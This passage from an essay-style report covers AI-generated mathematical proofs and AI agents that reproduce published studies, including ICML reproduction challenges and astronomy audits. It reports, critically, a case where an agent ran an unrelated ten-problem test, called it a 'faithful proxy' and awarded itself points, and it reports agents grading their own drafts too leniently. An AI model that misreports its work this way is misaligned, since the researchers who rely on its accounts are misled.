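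The objection is right about the theorem, which is true however OpenAI found it. But OpenAI says it published the result to report on the progress of its models. That is a separate, empirical claim about how much a model can do with how little help, which a Lean proof can't establish. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that the model "had simply been given the problem statement". OpenAI later wrote that people had moved agents between problems, added the Euler solution to their prompts and passed ideas between groups. Readers would need to see the prompts and messages to judge how much this help mattered.

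One commenter compared the search to a particle collider experiment, which few groups could afford to repeat even with full instructions. But OpenAI already has the log of messages, and publishing it would cost far less than producing it did. Companies have stronger commercial reasons to withhold weights and training data than to withhold a log, and another commenter doubted that mathematicians have enough leverage to change this. If OpenAI released only one of Mossel's four items, the log would probably be the best choice. Mossel considers the training data more important, but the log would show what people contributed, and other researchers could learn from it without access to the model.

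OpenAI has since received similar advice from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of its members, but it takes no payment and is independent of the company. It asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. According to Business Standard, the group urged companies to publish results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind them. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI also asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. OpenAI drew on the group's advice for its October 6 release but kept using an unreleased model.

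### The Exponential Time Hypothesis, published at once

On October 26 OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z", each involving at most three true-or-false variables. Solving it means finding values that satisfy every condition, and with n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed number c above zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Its refutation means that, however small c is, some method takes fewer steps once n is large enough.

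Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI released its model's output immediately and asked a group of experts to explain it. The group includes the scientists who first proposed the hypothesis. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, without needing the group's explanation, as Fortnow reported that month. Anthropic also posted its own refutation, based on an algorithm that one of its internal models had found on October 16.

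These responses improve understanding more than repeating OpenAI's search would have. A simpler proof checks the conclusion with a different argument, and people can also read it and build on it.

### The Yang–Mills proof, held back for review

OpenAI handled another result from the same announcement differently. This result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of three of the four known forces and is the subject of another Clay problem. Solving that problem requires proving that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced a proof of existence but gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it.

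On November 10 the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. It had checked that the formal statement matched the problem. It still withheld the written proof and said "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to turn the Lean code into readable explanations, as Woit reports in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*.

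The committee released the manuscript in late November, after criticism of the secrecy. It said it had felt responsible for checking such an important claim before distributing it. That would be a good reason if the claim had also stayed private, but OpenAI had already announced the result, so for a month outsiders could not examine the full argument behind it. Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* reports that AGMAI had called for the details to be released immediately.

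Access to the Lean code started a new argument about whether OpenAI had proved the right theorem. Woit objects that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes unless further properties of the theory are also proved. A proof of this kind takes a sequence of approximations and shows that some of them must converge, without showing much about what they converge to. For example, the numbers 0.9, −0.9, 0.99, −0.99 and so on all lie between −1 and 1, which guarantees that some selection of them converges, but one selection approaches 1 and another approaches −1.

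The committee judged that the proof settles the existence part. One of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official description with Witten, who calls the proof a "very important milestone". Their view carries weight, although Woit quotes their own description against them. Lean can't resolve this disagreement, because it checks that a theorem follows from its axioms, not whether it is the theorem the Clay Institute asked for.

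OpenAI had also announced proofs for the theory of the strong nuclear force and for what it called a "unified completion of the Standard Model" of particle physics. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls the committee's assessments of both proofs highly incomplete. He argues that the second proof has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it leaves out the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass.

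## AI agents set to repeat published studies

Few groups could afford to repeat OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search, but most published studies are far smaller. Those usually go unrepeated because too few people have the time. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), who work on agents that reproduce social science results, note that recent projects needed hundreds of trained researchers to assess a negligible fraction of that literature. An AI agent that can read a paper, run its code and compare the results could cover much more. Several groups tried this in 2026. Their agents failed to reproduce a large share of the claims, and it is often hard to tell whether the paper or the agent caused the failure.

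### The top papers of one conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) chose 168 papers for oral presentation in 2026, fewer than 1% of submissions. In July SAI Labs, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, had AI agents review all of them. The agents listed each paper's main claims and downloaded whatever code, data and models its authors had released. They then set up the software, ran the experiments and compared the results with each claim. A paper's score was the share of its testable claims that the agents reproduced.

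Only 104 of the 168 papers came with code, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). The main result concerns the 92 papers with at least five testable claims. 程 (2026) reports in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* that the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of these papers and more than 80% in only eight. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* gives the first threshold as "more than two" claims, which is correct for a paper with five claims, but in a paper with 20, more than 40% means at least nine.

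The study goes too far in calling the other 58 papers impossible to reproduce, since a paper with two of its five claims confirmed would be among them. The median score was between 28% and 30%, but this counts experiments that the agents never started, stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Leaving those out raises the median to between 42% and 50%, so a good part of the shortfall comes from experiments that the agents didn't or couldn't finish.

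The rest came from missing files, incomplete instructions, outdated software and results that differed from the published ones. Four papers depended on models that were no longer available. In one of the worst cases, a method's main claimed advantage was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Another paper had a table of scores assigned by a "judge" model, but its code contained neither the judge nor any script to produce the table.

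Money was also a limit. SAI estimated that rerunning one of these papers in full would cost a median of about $8,900 at Google's list prices. The cost would exceed $100,000 for 17 papers and reach nearly $2.2 million for one, 机器之心 reports.

### A third of the conference in 19 days

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a much broader and cheaper test with the research site alphaXiv. From July 15 to August 2, anyone could have a coding agent try to reproduce an ICML paper and publish a logbook of the attempt. An automated judge assessed the logbooks. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered the first 750 applicants $20 each in computing credit, a small fraction of the cost of an $8,900 experiment.

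Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that the competition's 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. That is about a third of the 6,552 papers ICML accepted, according to Коммерсантъ's *Рекорды, робототехника и эффективность*. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and considered 266 (12%) fully reproduced. In 23%, it found at least one claim that an agent had contradicted or that was in dispute.

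For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. When two teams reach opposite verdicts on the same claim, at least one of them has made a mistake or tested something else. One entry, published as *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, shows how an agent can end up testing something else. Instead of running the paper's experiment, the agent gave ten mathematics problems to a different model, a test that could reveal almost nothing about the paper. The model solved three, and letting it try more than once did not help. The agent called this a "faithful API-accessible proxy" for the paper's claims and estimated that it had earned two points, at the reduced rate for "toy-scale" tests.

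### Twelve versions of one measurement

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, looked more closely at why an agent's number may differ from the published one. They began with a 2022 paper by Hans-Walter Rix and colleagues about old stars near the center of the Milky Way. These stars are "metal-poor", meaning that they contain few elements heavier than helium. In every run, the agents confirmed that such stars cluster around the center. But they could not recover the paper's figure for how widely the stars are spread, about 2.7 kiloparsecs. (A kiloparsec is about 3,260 light-years.)

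The agents identified three choices that the written method left open:

- **Which stars to include.** The stated selection rule gave nearly 30,000 stars, but the published analysis used about 18,000 to 20,000. Wang's team tried three definitions of the sample.
- **Which part of the sky to use.** The analysis could cover the whole sky or leave out the band within five degrees of the Milky Way's plane.
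- **Whether to correct the parallaxes.** These are the measurements that give the stars' distances, and they contain a small systematic error.

The options combine into 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of the analysis, each of which an astronomer could defend. The team fixed the list before running any of them and did not use the published figure to choose among them. All twelve ran successfully and gave spreads from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one gave about 2.70 kiloparsecs, and it used one particular sample, the whole sky and the parallax correction.

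A parallax is a star's apparent shift against the background as the Earth moves around the Sun. The European satellite Gaia measures it in milliarcseconds, and the star's distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax. Gaia's values are on average slightly too small, so Rix's paper gives a correction of +0.02 milliarcseconds. This correction is tiny, but it has a large effect on the calculated distances of distant stars.

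Suppose Gaia measures a star's parallax as 0.105. The star then seems to be 1/0.105 = 9.5 kiloparsecs away. The correction raises the parallax to 0.125 and reduces the distance to 8.0 kiloparsecs, roughly that of the Galactic center. The difference of 1.5 kiloparsecs is more than half of the spread that Rix's team was measuring. For a nearby star with a parallax of 10, the same correction changes the distance by only 0.2%.

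Rix's paper states the correction and cites the study behind it, but doesn't list it again as a step in calculating the spread. The agents read the correction but didn't connect it with that calculation until they had done the calculation and the twelve results showed how much the correction mattered. An experienced astronomer would probably have made the connection at once, knowing how small parallaxes are at that distance.

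### Why a matching number can be luck

It is tempting to conclude that the version that gave 2.70 is what Rix's team did. But a published value of "about 2.7" covers anything from 2.65 to 2.75. If the twelve results had landed at random between 2.16 and 3.53, each would have had a 7.3% chance of falling in that range. The chance that at least one did would be

1 − (1 − 0.073)¹² ≈ 60%

The real results are not random, because all twelve versions use much of the same data. Still, one match in twelve attempts is weak evidence. Two mistakes can also cancel out, for example if the wrong sample makes the spread too small and a missing correction makes it too large.

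The paper's text is a better reason to apply the correction, but applying it only reduces the twelve versions to six. More runs cannot settle the choice of sample, but an exact list of the stars that Rix's team used would.

The AI company K-Dense argues that reproducing studies is a safer job for machines than making new claims, because anyone can compare the resulting number with the published one. The comparison is easy, but a match doesn't show that the agent followed the original method or that the method was right, as the civil war studies made clear.

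### Eleven of thirteen Nature papers

Wang and colleagues also had agents work through 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*. Two different language models examined each paper, another agent reconciled their findings, and a human expert reviewed what remained. For 11 of the 13 papers, reaching the published number required at least one choice that the paper did not specify.

One paper, on very large structures in the distribution of galaxies, gives the number of simulated universes in its test as 330 in the text, 1,000 in one part of a figure and 200 in another. A paper on satellites that spoil telescope images gives a space telescope's altitude as 650 kilometers in one place and 700 in another. More often, papers leave out details, such as the version and settings of the software used to fit galaxies' shapes in a paper on two galaxies from the early universe.

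A single unstated setting was enough to put a paper on the list, whether or not it would have changed the result much, so the count of 11 doesn't mean that 11 reproductions failed. Wang's team notes that it doesn't mean 11 of the papers are wrong either.

Some of the agents' complaints also came from their own mistakes. They queried a simulation with "1,0243" particles, which is almost certainly 1,024³ with its exponent flattened when software extracted the text. In a paper on six planets around one star, they noticed that the outermost planet's predicted orbital period differs from the measured one by 133 times the measurement error. The difference had an ordinary explanation in how the planets' orbits relate to one another. The team says it marked doubtful items as unverified and did not count them as confirmed.

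Wang's own paper is also underspecified. Its methods section still has a placeholder for the model names, settings and number of runs, so nobody could repeat the audit from the text.

### The paper, the description or the agent

A failed reproduction can have at least three causes, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

| Cause | Example | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The original is wrong | A paper reports training 0.77% of a model, but the released version trained 6.31% | The version that produced the published results |
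| The method is underspecified | Rix's selection rule gives too many stars | The original list of stars |
| The agent is at fault | An agent tests a different model on ten mathematics problems | The agent's logbook |

Even the first example is uncertain, because the authors may have uploaded the wrong file. A retired model or a lack of hardware can also stop a reproduction, even when the paper and the agent are both sound. SAI's percentages combine all these causes, so they measure how much of the work an outsider's agent could confirm in July 2026 and are a poor guide to how much of it is true.

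When an AI model's results differ from published data, people may at first misjudge the cause. Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, was using a model to predict boiling points and assumed it was wrong when its predictions kept differing from a standard reference database. Qazinform reports that Pios then checked the original literature by hand and found that the errors were in the database. Some came from inaccurate measurements made about a century ago.

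For a computational paper, a sensible first step is to have a second agent, built on a different model, repeat the work without seeing the first agent's attempt. If both get the same number and it differs from the published one, the agents are less likely to be the problem. But Rix's paper gives reason for caution, because Wang's team used at least two models for every analysis and still did not see the connection until the twelve results were in.

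### Scores on reproduction tests

An early benchmark, PaperBench, asked agents to rebuild ICML papers from scratch, without the authors' code. It divided the work into 8,316 small tasks. Starace and colleagues reported in *PaperBench* that the best agent in 2025, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. The grading was partly automatic. According to *PaperBench*, the best judge model reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human graders, so its verdicts were useful but often differed from theirs.

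Today's models are far stronger and score much higher on newer tests, though the tasks in those tests are easier or defined differently. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes twelve runs on four papers in which the agent matched all 158 of its targets. The software accepted a run as complete only if the agent's files contained evidence, rather than relying on the agent's final message. But the agent itself divided each paper into targets, and the runs differed both in how they divided the papers and in how closely they matched the published numbers.

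How an agent divides a paper into targets can change its score considerably. Suppose a paper makes two claims and the agent reproduces only one, for a score of 50%. If the agent instead counts the successful claim as four targets, one for each row of a table, it scores four out of five, or 80%, for the same work. Differences in the choice of papers and the scoring probably explain more of the gap between 158 out of 158 here and a median near 30% in SAI's study than differences between the agents do.

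*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts a paper's claims, compares them with related work and runs any available code, with a fixed limit on repairs. The system covered 84% of 463 major claims in 35 papers. A claim counts as covered if the system addressed it, so some of the covered claims may have failed the test.

### Agents checking agents

The strongest argument for handing this work to machines is the volume of research. Submissions to ICML roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026, Коммерсантъ reports, while the number of experts able to check them surely did not. King's robot Eve needed about 18 months for its 74 statements, whereas the ICML competition, which involved no cell culture, covered 2,226 papers in 19 days. The political scientist Roger Pielke argues that checking published work now takes far fewer resources than it used to, since a well-written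 paper already serves as a detailed prompt (Pielke, in *The Coming Replication Revolution*).

AI-written papers need close checking. A Carnegie Mellon team working with US national laboratories assessed 135 of them and found integrity defects in 114, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*. None met all the criteria scientists had set. Such defects often aren't visible in the finished manuscript.

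Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes an experiment in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories posted studies to a shared server and reviewed one another for twelve weeks. The agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. Most of the experiments used fairly small open models, so other agents could rerun them. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Maier considers the agents reliable checkers when they ran the code.

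About two-thirds of those agents ran on Claude models, however, and a checker built on the same model as the author may overlook the same things. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 of 100 flawed papers. About four would get past both if their misses were unrelated, but if both missed the same 20, the second checker would add nothing. Using models from different companies should help, but those models learn from much of the same text, and papers tend to leave out the kind of craft knowledge that Wang's agents had trouble with. People also share blind spots, as the critics of the first civil war paper did.

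Some direct evidence suggests that agents review their own work too leniently. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a study in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote papers and reviewed their own drafts. Over ten rounds on one paper, the agent mostly rated its work a "weak reject", while human experts rejected it outright. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of several outside review tools. The reviews did raise many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents largely failed to fix them, and a better reviewer would have done little to prevent that failure.

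### False alarms and misses

Measured error rates have improved quickly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from 2025, tested models on 83 papers containing 91 errors that had led to a correction or retraction. No model found more than about 21% of the errors.

In November 2026, GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* described a test of 15 models on medical trial reports. Researchers had planted errors in three of these reports for a 2008 study, in which 607 human reviewers found 27% of the errors on average. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and the weakest model found more than half. The comparison favors the models because nobody had asked the reviewers to list every error. A reviewer who found one fatal flaw could reasonably stop, while a model keeps looking. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones.

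Luo's auditor also raised many false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on published AI papers, and human experts confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 findings they reviewed. The checker reported an average of 4.7 errors per paper, so at that rate slightly less than one warning per paper would be false. It flagged something in 99.2% of the papers, but most of the errors it found were minor. About 31% of the papers from NeurIPS, a leading conference, had an error that might affect how readers interpret the results.

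A false alarm matters less when it goes to a paper's own authors, who know the work and can dismiss the error in minutes. Qazinform reported that in a survey of 733 researchers who had submitted papers to ICML, 35% said a Google checking tool had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said it had led them to run more experiments.

In late 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen shared an anonymous, AI-assisted audit of 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of inequality support arguments for a wealth tax. Pielke reports that the audit listed 147 serious problems, classing 94 as contestable choices and 53 as defects, but found none severe enough to overturn a paper's core result. Zucman called it an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it appeared six days before California voted on a tax on billionaires. The auditors published their findings but not the code or data behind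 them, so outsiders have to redo the work to find out which of the 53 defects are real.
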